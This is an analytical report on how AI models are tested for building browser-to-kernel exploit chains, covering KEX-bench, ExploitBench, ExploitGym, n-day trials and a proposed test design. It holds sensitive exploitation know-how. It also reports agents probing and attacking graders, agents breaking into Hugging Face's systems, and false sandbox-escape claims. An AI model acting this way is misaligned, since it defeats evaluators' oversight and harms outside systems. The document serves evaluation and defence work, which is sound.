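In ExploitGym, models differed most on kernel tasks. KEX-bench, published in September 2026, helps explain why these tasks are so hard. Jang, Lee and colleagues built its 45 tasks from 40 known vulnerabilities, 20 in Linux and 20 in Windows (*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, 2026). Each task calls for a single primitive. On Linux, the agent must find the kernel's randomised address, redirect the kernel to a chosen address, or read or overwrite a block of memory that the testers planted. On Windows, it must write a chosen value to a chosen place in kernel memory.

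A checker outside the agent's program inspects the kernel and accepts only the exact effect the task requires. The targets change from run to run, so an agent can't reuse an old answer.

The best combination of agent and model was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. With only a description of the bug and the fix, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. When it also had a proof of concept, a program that triggers the bug, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks, or 69 percent overall. Across all eleven combinations, the proof of concept raised the success rate from 7.5 to 22.8 percent.

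Agents often triggered the bug but failed to exploit it. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but produced the required primitive in only 14. GPT-5.4 triggered a fault in 17 and solved five.

Almost any misuse of memory can crash a kernel, but a primitive requires control over what is in that memory when the mistake happens. The agent has to get the kernel to place a useful object in the right spot, keep the system running after the corruption, and then hit its target. Every program on the machine shares the kernel's heap, so other activity keeps disturbing the layout. Some bugs also work only if two operations happen at almost the same moment. When an attempt fails, the agent learns very little from the crash about how close it came. In one Linux task that no combination solved, even with a proof of concept, the agents could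 trigger the bug but could not make two objects overlap reliably enough to learn the address they needed.

Weaker models often failed because their code never reached the bug or because they gave up with much of their budget unspent. On Windows, even the strongest agents caused a confirmed crash in only five of 20 tasks, perhaps because they had to work from compiled drivers without source code. Jang and colleagues caution against concluding that Windows is harder to exploit, since the Windows tasks also used a different primitive and different tools.

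A single attempt can also be misleading. In five further runs with proofs of concept, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks each time, but it solved 21 of them at least once. The harness had a large effect too. With the same proofs of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks through Claude Code and 10 through OpenCode, a rival tool.

The newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were already old when it was published. Opus 4.6 did far worse on ExploitGym, where it solved one of 193 kernel tasks. The bugs and time limits differ, but the contrast suggests that producing one primitive is much easier than finishing a kernel exploit. A high score on KEX-bench would therefore be weak evidence that a model can build a chain.

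The Linux tasks stop short of kernel control, at a single primitive (one building block of an exploit). The Windows tasks get much closer because they end with a chosen write in kernel memory, which attackers can turn into full privileges using standard methods. In both sets, the agent starts out able to run a program on the machine, and no task combines two primitives.

### Crash tests and private suites

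SEC-bench's V8 track stops much earlier. Its results page lists 103 V8 bugs, of which GPT-5.4 solved 33 through Codex. Solving a bug means producing an input that visibly triggers it. In 13 of the 33, the input caused a memory access outside the engine sandbox, and in the others it caused a crash or a failed internal check. None of these is a working exploit, so even the best result falls short of control inside the engine sandbox, the ladder's lowest end point.

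The page also credits the model with $486,000 of "bounty solved", the total that Google paid for the original reports. Six of the solved bugs had earned $55,000 each, but triggering a known bug again would earn far less. The solved tasks cost between $0.94 and $17.99 in model charges, which better indicates how much work they took.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that AISI's report showed the biggest advance in planning: the model could draw up a series of steps, revise it when something failed and carry out an attack in several stages. Those skills would help with building an exploit chain, but an agent can also demonstrate them with stolen passwords and badly configured servers, without writing a memory-corruption exploit, so this finding doesn't place the model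 on the ladder. People also disagreed about how capable Mythos Preview was partly because some sceptics had judged an earlier version than the one AISI tested in April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

FrontierCyber, a private suite owned by the testing company Irregular, comes closer to real attacks because it uses current software and hardware with no planted bugs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very good for Sol, which solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, Elite.

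In one challenge, Astra found a new bug in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run native code. Irregular had switched off the browser's process sandbox for that challenge, so for browsers, even this harder kind of test stopped at native code in the renderer. OpenAI reported that Astra had built a browser chain that escaped the sandbox, but that result came from an expert-led assessment, not a benchmark.

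### Why public tests stop short

Until 2026 a longer test would have been of little use, because nearly every model would have scored zero. Even in May, seven of ExploitBench's eight public models never escaped the engine sandbox in the standard runs. That reason no longer holds, because existing tests are now too easy for the best models and hide the differences between them. Epoch AI found that older security benchmarks had made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look closer than they were, since both scored near the maximum.

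Automatic grading also works best with one known bug per task, because the grader can run the same exploit against a vulnerable build and a fixed one. ExploitBench's finer checks depend on details of V8, so another JavaScript engine would need its own checks. To award partial credit for a chain through the browser and the kernel, testers would need separate checks for each stage.

Checking the end point is much easier, though. ExploitGym already does this by testing whether the agent can retrieve a secret from a protected disk, and the ladder's proof of a process-sandbox escape works the same way. It is still hard to work out which bugs the agent used. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 of its 210 secrets through a different vulnerability from the assigned one. That spoils a test of whether a model can exploit a particular bug, but it hardly matters if the test is whether the model can get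 out of the browser by any route. Grading is therefore a good reason to limit a test to one bug only if the test is about that bug.

The supply of bugs is a harder problem. ExploitBench gives each bug its own copy of V8 from just before the fix, but a test that gives the model all the bugs for a browser chain needs them all to exist in the same build of Chrome. If the chain continues to the kernel, it also needs a kernel bug in a version of the operating system that runs that build. Developers fix these bugs at different times, and outsiders seldom learn of a full set. Real attacks sometimes reveal a full set, as BlueMoon did with its three bugs, but analysts never recovered the renderer half of ForumTroll.

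Testers can avoid the shortage of matching bugs by supplying none, as Irregular does, or only some of them. The strongest models may find the missing bugs themselves, as Astra did with its two zero-days. But if a model doesn't finish, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill to exploit bugs or just didn't find a suitable one. The shortage is still a serious obstacle to testing exploitation alone.

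Cost matters mainly to academics. An ExploitBench attempt with Mythos Preview cost $203.93 on average, or $298.59 with nudges. Testing one model three times on each of 41 bugs would therefore cost about $25,000, or $37,000 with nudges. One pass through ExploitGym with GPT-5.5 cost about $31,000, and Wang and colleagues gave only two models the six-hour limit because of the expense. Twenty attempts on the scale of XBOW's $40,000 project would cost $800,000, though a test that supplies the bugs would probably cost less.

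Longer chains may be less expensive to test than *ExploitBench* seems to imply. The paper states that each step took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but its own figures show a much gentler rise. Mythos Preview typically had its first engine primitives by turn 40, could read and write memory inside the engine sandbox by turn 60, and ran native code between turns 110 and 200. Prices can also fall quickly. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per attempt in the standard harness but $10 through Codex, where its results were slightly better. An AI developer or a government institute could afford a proper chain test today, while most university groups would need a sponsor.

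The danger of releasing a working exploit chain has become a stronger reason for public benchmarks to stop short of one. Someone who obtains an isolated kernel primitive still has a lot of work to do before attacking anyone, whereas a finished chain is almost a usable weapon. KEX-bench lists its restriction to primitives among its ethical safeguards. The ExploitBench team published its code, its test environments and the transcripts of the public models. Publishing the same material for complete chains would be much harder to justify.

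Running the test can also cause harm before anyone publishes anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A full-chain test would give such agents practice in escaping confinement, so it needs much stronger isolation than a benchmark anyone can download and run. Testers can still publish the end points and success rates while keeping the exploits private. Irregular did this with Astra's zero-days, which it described only in general terms while the vendors worked on fixes.

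## Using patched vulnerabilities as a safer substitute

Testers can measure chain building without creating new zero-day exploits by using vulnerabilities that vendors have already fixed, known as n-days. These exploits work only on out-of-date software, and nobody has to keep a new flaw secret while a vendor repairs it. However, the results are harder to interpret, because a public fix gives the model help that an attacker hunting for new bugs wouldn't have, and the model may have read about the bug during training. Anthropic and Hacktron have both run n-day trials. None of the trials went from a web page to the kernel, but they show how much each design choice matters.

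### Choosing a version and a set of bugs

Every bug exists in a range of versions, from the one where it first appeared to the last one before the fix, and the ranges of all the bugs in a chain have to overlap. Suppose a V8 bug affects Chrome 140 to 146, an engine-sandbox bug affects 130 to 143, and a process-sandbox bug affects 142 to 150. Only versions 142 and 143 contain all three. A kernel bug is easier to fit in, because testers can choose any operating system release that runs that version of Chrome.

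Older versions make the search easier because known bugs accumulate in them. In April 2026, when Chrome 147 was the newest version, Hacktron listed apps on one researcher's computer that contained versions from Chrome 132 (Slack) to Chrome 146 (Claude Desktop). The researcher wrote that public process-sandbox escapes existed for all of them, though he didn't build one. The disadvantages of an old version are that it lacks newer mitigations and that more people have written about its bugs. Recent versions can also work. The Chrome 149 release that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attacked contained three useful V8 bugs with public fixes.

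Testers could also undo a fix in the browser's source code and compile their own copy. That gives them far more bugs to choose from, but nobody ever used that version of the browser, so the result is weaker evidence about real attacks.

Each bug in the chain must also give the attacker what the next one requires. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two Linux exploits from Anthropic need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines withhold. A confined renderer would almost certainly lack it, so neither exploit could finish a browser chain. Exploits must also work on the target's processor. Jaiswal couldn't reuse Hacktron's earlier V8 exploit against PostHog because it worked only on ARM chips, and he assumed that PostHog's servers used x86.

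Testers can only convincingly confirm that the bugs fit together by having an expert build the chain first. Otherwise, if every model fails, they can't tell whether the task was possible. Bugs that someone has already exploited are a partial substitute. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Linux bugs from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits. Their use in kernelCTF shows that each bug can be exploited by itself, but not that the exploit would run from inside a renderer. The bugs from a real attack, such as BlueMoon, certainly fit together, but analysts will already have described them in public.

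### Deciding what the model sees

Most public bugs have a CVE, an entry in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a short description. For open-source software, anyone can also read the fix. Many fixes come with a regression test, a small program that checks whether the bug has returned and often triggers it in an unfixed version. The description, the fix and the test each reduce the work needed to build an exploit.

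| What the model receives | What it still has to do before building primitives |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the bugs | Find a flaw, which may not be the one the testers had in mind |
| A list of all recent fixes | Choose the bugs that an attacker could use, then trigger them |
| The CVE description | Find the faulty code, then trigger the bug |
| The fix without its regression test | Work out from the change how to trigger the bug |
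| The fix with its regression test | Often only adapt the test |
| An input that crashes the program | Understand why it crashes |

Giving the model only the fix is probably the most realistic choice for open-source targets. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which tests whether models can use a fix to write a program that triggers the vulnerability, finds that having only the fix is common in practice.

The regression test is easy to overlook. *ExploitBench* leaves it in to supply each fix exactly as the developers published it, even though this makes the lower tiers easier. When Jaiswal tried several models on the PostHog bugs, Kimi 2.7 made its first illegitimate memory access about 20 minutes after reading the regression test. In the Firefox trial described in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic team removed the tests and gave the model the changed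 code, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and one build from before the fix and one from after.

Tests on closed-source software need different materials. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues supplied what an attacker could have on the day of the update: the old and new versions of the programs, Microsoft's public debugging information and advisory, an automatic reconstruction of the source code, and a list of the changed functions.

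If testers in a chain test give the model only three fixes, and those three form a chain, the selection itself reveals which bugs to combine. Testers can avoid this by mixing the useful fixes with a few dozen others from the same period.

### Setting the budget

Xiao and colleagues allowed three million tokens (words or parts of words) for each attempt on Firefox, while Pedhapati reports that Sol Ultra used 2.10 billion on its Chrome exploit, about 700 times as many. The model wrote only about six million of those and read the rest, much of it repeatedly. The two trials may not count tokens in the same way, but a budget designed for one bug is too small for a chain of several stages. Testers can estimate a starting budget by measuring how many tokens a strong model uses on each stage of the expert's chain separately, then adding a generous margin for joining the stages.

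Each condition also needs repeated runs. Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each of 18 Firefox bugs, asking only for a crash. Mythos Preview produced a crash every time on seven bugs, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

Testers have to decide in advance when to stop a run. If they stop because the model seems stuck, the result depends partly on their own judgement of the ability they are trying to measure.

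### Anthropic's Linux, Firefox and Windows trials

In the Linux trial, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory-corruption vulnerabilities reported in 2024 and 2025. Without human help after the first prompt, the model judged 40 of them potentially exploitable and tried to write a kernel privilege escalation exploit for each. It was allowed to use other bugs as well, and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

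That means the model succeeded on more than half of the bugs it had picked, or at least 21 of the original 100. Carlini and colleagues give no exact number and don't report whether any of the 60 rejected bugs were exploitable, so readers can't judge from this trial how well the model selected bugs. They describe two of the exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They thought these two showed the model at its best, so the costs may not be typical.

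The more expensive exploit is more relevant to chains. Its starting bug let an attacker read a single byte of kernel memory, which can't by itself give the attacker control. Mythos Preview extended it to read much more of the kernel's memory, then used a second, unrelated n-day to take control. Both bugs were in the kernel, so the exploit combined two vulnerabilities but crossed only one boundary.

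Two months later, the Firefox and Windows trials measured crashes and working exploits separately. Each model had three attempts at each bug.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits (of 18) | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is much larger for exploits than for crashes. On Windows, Opus 4.8 repeatedly obtained all the primitives it seemed to need (reading and writing kernel memory and finding the kernel's randomised address) but never combined them to take control of the machine. If the test had stopped at primitives, Opus 4.8 would have scored close to Mythos Preview.

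Readers can easily mistake crash results for exploit results. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reported that Mythos Preview had developed exploits for 18 of the 21 Windows bugs, the first in 31 minutes, but both figures refer to crashes. The eight actual exploits cost $15,700 in model charges, or about $2,000 each.

Xiao and colleagues call the Windows exploits "full exploit chains" because each combines several primitives. Each starts from a program already running as an ordinary user, so it would be at most one stage of a browser attack. The Firefox exploits end with native code running in the engine's command-line shell. Nobody tried to connect the two sets, and they were incompatible anyway because the Firefox trial ran on Linux.

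### Hacktron's trials

Hacktron's two Chrome trials were much closer to chain building because the models had to combine several bugs, but they were also much less controlled. The April 2026 Discord trial took a week, cost $2,283 and required about 20 hours of human help, and Claude Opus used 2.3 billion tokens. The researcher also chose the engine-sandbox bug from Chromium's public bug tracker and told Claude to combine it with the V8 bug.

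In July, Pedhapati gave the same task to Sol Ultra, the cheaper Sol Medium and xAI's Grok 4.5, using a recent version of Chrome. Only Sol Ultra finished. The other two learned addresses outside the engine sandbox but couldn't read and write there at will, and Pedhapati stopped them because they seemed to be getting nowhere. By then Sol Medium had used about 430 million tokens and Grok about 458 million, roughly a fifth of what Sol Ultra used. They may well have been stuck, but with one run each and such unequal budgets, the trial can't establish how much the models differ in ability.

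Grok did much better in another Hacktron test, which is a reason to interpret its failure cautiously. In Jaiswal's comparison on the PostHog bugs, Grok 4.5 finished the whole exploit faster than any other model, in under two hours and without a hint. The researcher had already chosen the bugs for that test, and the target was the older Chrome 139. In Pedhapati's trial, Grok had to pick its own bugs from V8's list of fixes. The targets also differ in other ways, so bug selection may not explain the whole gap, but the same model can look very capable or incapable depending on how an n-day test is designed.

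Hacktron sells security testing, and all these results come from its own reports of its work. Its website also advertises a partnership with OpenAI, whose model won the July comparison. The company published Sol Ultra's exploit, so outsiders can check whether the code works, but not how much the "limited nudges" Pedhapati mentions contributed. Anthropic has a similar interest in its own results, although its automatic graders leave less room for judgement.

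### How n-days overstate ability

An n-day test overstates what a model could do against fully updated software when the fix leads it to a bug it wouldn't otherwise have found. Neither Anthropic nor Hacktron reports testing the model on the same bugs without showing it the fixes, so their results don't measure the size of this effect.

Models may also have memorized the answer, since public vulnerabilities and descriptions of how to exploit them are probably in the training data of most current models. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities with AI, cites studies in which models scored much higher on test questions that had leaked into their training data. Carlini and colleagues saw direct signs of memorization when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit certain Linux bugs and it referred, in a few cases, to published walkthroughs. They still doubt that memorization explains the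 exploits they describe, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for zero-days.

Randomised grading only partly solves the problem of memorisation. ExploitBench's reshuffled memory layouts defeated 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, but a remembered exploit that works out its addresses as it runs would still pass. ExploitBench does not claim to have ruled out memorisation. In the transcripts, its researchers mostly saw models recalling general techniques and applying them to the fix, which is also how human experts work and hardly counts as cheating.

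The best evidence against memorisation as the main explanation comes from bugs made public after a model's training data ends. All 21 Windows bugs met that condition, and Mythos Preview exploited eight of them. In Pu and colleagues' kernel study, an OpenAI model given only the fix triggered 56 of 100 bugs, and it still succeeded more than half the time on bugs reported after its training cutoff. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) likewise found no significant difference in models' reasoning errors on newer vulnerabilities. But the last two studies tested crashes and code analysis, and a published walkthrough would help most with the later steps of exploitation. For those steps, the Windows trial is the strongest evidence against memorisation.

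### How n-days understate ability

A test with assigned bugs can also make a model look weaker than it is. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks using the assigned bug. Counting any route, Cheng and colleagues report that it retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, or 44 percent more. For Opus 4.6, the corresponding counts were 15 and 36. Restricting a model to assigned bugs probably matters more in a chain, because one bug that is hard to exploit blocks every later stage.

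Letting a model choose its own bugs doesn't always help it, however. In the Discord trial, Claude spent most of its tokens on bugs that led nowhere. A weak model may do better when a tester assigns it a good bug, though a strong model may do better when it can look for an easier one.

### Controls

The simplest control is to use bugs that became public after the training cutoff of every model in the test. A bug counts as public from its first public trace, which can be earlier than its CVE. One of the two bugs in Anthropic's Linux walkthroughs first appeared in a public report from an automated testing tool. Testers also have to ask the developer whether later rounds of training included material from after the stated cutoff.

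This control conflicts with the original reason for using n-days. The more recent a bug is, the more people still run vulnerable software, so the tests least affected by memorisation also produce the most dangerous exploits. Carlini and colleagues published walkthroughs only for bugs fixed more than a year earlier, while Xiao and colleagues used Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. A reasonable compromise is to test recent bugs privately and publish only the success rates.

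Testers who can't find enough recent bugs for a whole chain can mix old and new ones. Before the test, they should search write-ups, contest entries and code repositories for published exploits of each bug. The model should have no internet access during the test, and testers should search its transcripts afterwards for references to those exploits. Finding none doesn't rule out memorization, since the model can use a technique from its training data without naming the source. Reporting results separately for bugs with and without a public exploit would at least show whether the results differ much.

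Finally, testers can test a model on the same target with and without showing it the fixes. If it completes the chain in 12 of 20 runs with the fixes and 2 of 20 without, it is good at turning public fixes into attacks but seldom succeeds without them. In the runs without fixes, the grader should accept any route to the end point and record which bugs the model used. *N-Day-Bench*, by mufeedvh, hides fixes in this way, but tests only whether a model can find the bug. It gives the model 24 commands to explore the code and write a report, which a separate AI judge scores.

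### Why n-day skill is dangerous in itself

Someone who can exploit only n-days can still do a great deal of damage, because software often stays unpatched long after its developers release a fix. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant update. Defenders could once count on such a delay between a patch and an attack. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

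Part of the delay comes before users can install a fix. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's trial were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, so an attacker with the same model could have had a working exploit 18 days before that release. BlueMoon's operators used the same kind of gap in Chrome.

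The rest of the delay comes after the release. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Linux is slower because each distribution has to copy fixes into its own version of the kernel. Pu and colleagues write that this often takes dozens of days and some fixes are overlooked for more than six months. Industrial equipment and medical devices can remain vulnerable even longer.

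Vendors' advice about which updates are urgent may also be out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It also gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

An exploit is only part of an attack, since the attacker still has to find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection. But these steps may be a small obstacle. Jaiswal, for example, used a known bug to break into PostHog's production system after about 36 hours of work with Claude.

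Testers should judge the danger of an n-day chain by how many people still run the vulnerable code, not by the date of the fix. Waiting ninety days after a fix may be enough for Firefox, which updates itself, but it is far too short for V8, because apps such as Slack and Discord bundle their own copies and can fall many versions behind Chrome.

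## Building realistic browser, phone and kernel targets

Once testers have chosen the bugs, they need a machine for the model to attack. Realistic targets run slowly and are hard to inspect, so testers are tempted to take shortcuts, many of which remove a defence or a whole security boundary. A good compromise is to let the model practise on copies with debugging tools, then run its finished exploit on a separate copy that matches what users have.

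### Browsers

Testers can use the engine's command-line shell, a browser they compile themselves, or the signed release that users download.

| Target | Boundaries it contains | Differences from a user's browser | Where the checks can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine shell | Engine sandbox | No other browser processes, extra test functions | Inside the engine |
| Browser compiled by the testers | Engine sandbox and process sandbox | Some defences missing, extra error checks in debug builds | Inside the browser or outside it |
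| Signed release | Engine sandbox and process sandbox | None in the program, but settings may differ | Outside the browser only |

The shell starts quickly and is easy to grade, but testers have to modify it first because it normally includes functions for reading files and running commands. Wang and colleagues removed these from ExploitGym's shell and kept only a few functions that real bugs needed.

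The shell also lacks conditions that can determine whether a bug is exploitable. Esage couldn't exploit a bug in Chrome's browser process that freed the same memory twice. Chrome keeps a separate list of free memory for each thread, and the bug reused the block before she could fill it from another thread. Chrome's developers had built these lists for speed rather than security. She also points out that an attacker who needs a leaked memory address must find the leak in the same process as the main bug. A chain through two processes may therefore need two leaks, while the shell has only one process.

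Testers who compile a browser themselves can include the process sandbox and add checks to the browser. By default, though, their build lacks some defences of the official release. For Chrome 148, Esage lists among the missing defences a check on indirect function calls on Linux and a scheme that scrambles the numbering of messages between processes so that an attacker can't easily probe them. Compiling with the official settings should restore most of these defences.

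Debug builds have the opposite problem, because their extra checks stop the program at errors that would not stop a release build. In one ExploitGym task, the input supplied with the bug crashed only the debug build, while the release build reported an ordinary JavaScript error. GPT-5.4 still turned the bug into a working exploit with the defences off. A grader that counted debug crashes would have given credit for the supplied input alone.

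Chrome's signed release includes all its defences, but its settings vary because Google turns some features on for selected users through remote trials. Esage ran into a memory quarantine that is normally off but that a trial had enabled in Chrome's Dev channel. A test machine without internet access may never receive such trials, so testers should copy the settings from a connected browser and report them. Some defences also need particular processor features, and a virtual machine that hides those features from Chrome disables the defences without warning.

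How testers start the browser also affects how realistic the target is. Automation tools often launch Chrome with extra options. Inside a container (a lightweight package that isolates programs but shares the host's kernel), people often switch off the process sandbox because the container blocks kernel features the sandbox needs. The final test should therefore open an ordinary link in a normally started browser on a full virtual machine, and testers should confirm that the renderer is confined.

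### Kernels

Kernel tests need virtual machines, each with its own kernel, because a kernel exploit run in a container would attack the testers' own server. ExploitGym starts a new virtual machine for every connection, and the agent can ask for a reset.

Resets are essential because a failed kernel exploit often crashes the whole machine. The harness has to detect the crash or freeze, save the kernel's last messages and restore a clean copy of the machine. On Windows, Jang and colleagues run the vulnerable kernel in one virtual machine and a debugger in another, so they can inspect the kernel even after a crash. They restore a saved disk after each attempt. During practice, it is reasonable to give the model unlimited resets and a debugger, since real attackers have both in their own labs. In the final test, the model should get one visit and no resets, because a crash would end a real attack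 and might alert the victim.

The final target should not have debugging enabled. Windows turns off some of its kernel integrity checks when it starts in debugging mode. On Linux, a kernel compiled to detect memory errors arranges memory differently and reports misuse that an ordinary kernel would miss.

The default configuration determines how much of the kernel an attacker can reach. KEX-bench compiles each vulnerable Linux kernel with the necessary components turned on, but an ordinary machine may not have them. ExploitGym lets testers switch off user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary programs limited administrator powers and so exposes more kernel code. Switching off user namespaces also affects browser chains, because Chrome's sandbox on Linux uses them. The safest choice is the standard kernel of a popular Linux distribution with its default settings.

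Windows is the more realistic target for desktop attacks, but Microsoft's licence prevents testers from sharing Windows disk images. Jang and colleagues instead publish scripts for building the images. Two teams could still build slightly different machines, so each should publish hashes of its system files.

### Phones

The public exploit benchmarks don't test phones, and Wang and colleagues list iOS and Android among the targets that ExploitGym leaves out.

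Android emulators run the real Android system on virtual hardware. Testers can run many at once and reset them quickly, but emulators use a generic kernel and lack the phone maker's own drivers for graphics and other chips, which real kernel exploits often attack. They may also lack hardware defences such as memory tagging, which catches many invalid memory accesses. Chrome also has different defences on Android. According to Esage, MiraclePtr does not protect the renderer there, and Chrome only partly separates websites into different processes on phones with little memory. How much memory a tester gives an emulator could therefore change how fully Chrome separates websites.

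On some physical Android phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader and install a chosen version of Android over a cable. Testers can use a rack of identical phones as resettable targets, though each reset takes longer than on an emulator. They should relock the bootloaders before the final test, since unlocking weakens the phone's startup checks.

iPhones are much harder to test at scale. Apple's simulator for app developers runs apps as Mac programs and has no iPhone kernel. A normal iPhone gives its owner neither administrator access nor a kernel debugger. Apple also has to approve each installation of iOS, and it usually stops approving old versions soon after releasing a new one. Testers therefore can't reinstall a vulnerable version whenever they like, and one accidental update can make a phone useless for an n-day test.

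Apple's Security Research Device Program lends approved researchers iPhones on which they can run their own tools with high privileges. Apple decides who gets these phones, so a tester can't count on having enough for many simultaneous attempts. Corellium sells virtual iPhones that run on servers. Customers can copy, pause and inspect them, which largely solves the problem of scale. But defences such as pointer authentication depend on Apple's hardware, which a virtual iPhone only imitates. Testers would have to run known exploits on both virtual and real phones to check that the defences behave the same way.

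For either system, the model can practise on virtual phones, and testers can run the finished exploit on a smaller number of ordinary physical phones. Testers can send a message to the phone just before the run and count the exploit as successful if it returns the message's text, because a confined browser can't read another app's messages.

### Proving that the exploit worked

A model's report of a sandbox escape is sometimes false, so the grader needs independent evidence. The simplest evidence is the model's ability to produce a protected secret like ExploitGym's, which the grader should replace for every run.

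Reading a secret proves that an exploit can access data, but not always that it can run code. A logic flaw in the browser might leak a file to a web page without letting the attacker run code outside the sandbox. Testers can therefore require an action as well. In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, the exploit must start a helper program that has permission to read the secret. *ExploitBench* criticises this because a debug-only feature could also start the helper. Its own proof, a system call from the engine's main thread, is stricter but rejects some genuine exploits that finish on another thread. The stricter proof suits the renderer, where testers want to know whether the exploit runs native code in that process. For a sandbox escape, any route out should count, so a helper program is more suitable.

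An exploit that controls the kernel can also pass the checks for shallower end points, because it can read any file, including the one meant to prove an escape through the browser process. To recognise a jump straight from the renderer to the kernel, like BlueMoon's, testers need a time-stamped record of what each process did.

Testers who assigned particular bugs also have to check that the exploit used them. They can run it on copies of the target that each have one of the bugs fixed. If the exploit still works on a copy, it didn't need the bug that was fixed there. A failure is harder to interpret when the copy is a newer release, because updates also move code and data, which alone can break an exploit. ExploitGym relies on its AI judges instead. Where two judges scored the same attempts, they agreed on 294 of 313, and people decided the rest.

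The checker needs testing too. Jang and colleagues ran KEX-bench's Linux checker on four working exploits and 104 cases that should fail, including programs that did nothing, printed a false claim or triggered the bug without gaining the primitive. They ran each one three times, and the checker was right in all 324 runs. They tested the Windows checker less thoroughly. For a full chain, testers would need working and failing examples at every end point, and an expert's chain can supply the working ones.

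### How agents and graders go wrong

Agents sometimes probe or attack their graders. ExploitBench reports 19 serious cases in 615 runs in which agents looked for information about the grader or tried to gain extra privileges. In two more cases, agents tried to write files outside their workspace. The benchmark's controls blocked all of these attempts, and none earned credit. In early prototypes, an agent could read the grader's secrets from disk or fake a crash by making the program exit with the right code.

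Many benchmarks have weaker controls. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI system that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the task. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks in areas such as programming and web browsing, and its cheats earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. It could read each benchmark's code and was looking for cheats, so these results don't show how often ordinary agents cheat. None of the exploit benchmarks discussed here were among the ten.

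The flaws fell into eight classes. The two that most often made whole benchmarks vulnerable were running the agent and the grader in the same environment, and using a grader that relied on results the agent could have changed. Both are especially dangerous in an exploit test, because the agent's task is to take control of a machine. If the grader runs on a machine whose kernel the agent controls, the agent can make it report any result.

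Repairs often failed. One round of patches more than halved the share of vulnerable tasks on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds brought the share below 10 percent on those four, and to zero on two of them. Those four already had good isolation, but some of the others ran the agent and the grader in the same process, which a small patch can't fix. Designers of a chain test should therefore put the agent, the target and the grader on separate machines from the start. The BenchJack paper also offers a 30-question checklist, which includes an easy test for any benchmark. An agent that does nothing should score zero, so any higher score indicates a flaw.

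### A worked specification

The example browser-to-kernel test below uses Linux because testers can share the system images and read the kernel's code, although many more people use Chrome on Windows. It uses Chrome 148 because Esage has published an inventory of that version's defences.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Browser | Signed Chrome 148 for Linux with default settings, plus a record of the exact build and active trials |
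| Operating system | Debian 13 with a standard kernel that still contains the chosen kernel bug, and Secure Boot on |
| Bugs | A set that an expert has already chained, hidden among several dozen public fixes |
| Practice | Source code and two virtual machines, one with a kernel debugger, with unlimited resets |
| Final target | A new virtual machine that the model has never used, one visit to one link, no resets |
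| Attempts | 20 independent attempts of up to 72 hours each |
| Repeats | 50 runs of each finished exploit, each on a new copy |
| Logging | All commands, exploit versions, network traffic, process activity and kernel messages |

The logs should go immediately to a machine that the model can't reach, because an exploit that controls the kernel can erase local records. The logs will contain working exploits, so they need the same protection as the exploits themselves.

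Each end point has its own random value, which the grader replaces for every run.

| End point | Random value | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Control inside the engine sandbox | Numbers in the memory of a matching engine shell | The exploit reads and changes them |
| Native code in the renderer | A name supplied by the web page | The renderer's main thread takes that name |
| Code outside the process sandbox | A secret in the user's home folder | The exploit reports the secret and starts a checking program with the user's rights |
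| Kernel control | A number in kernel memory | The exploit changes it to a value the grader chose |
| Repeatable compromise | New values in all 50 runs | The kernel proof works in a stated share of the runs |

The first proof has to use the shell because testers can't add checks to the signed browser. The software that runs the virtual machine can verify the kernel proof from outside. Secure Boot prevents an attacker with administrator rights from loading new code into the kernel, so those rights alone aren't enough to produce the kernel proof.

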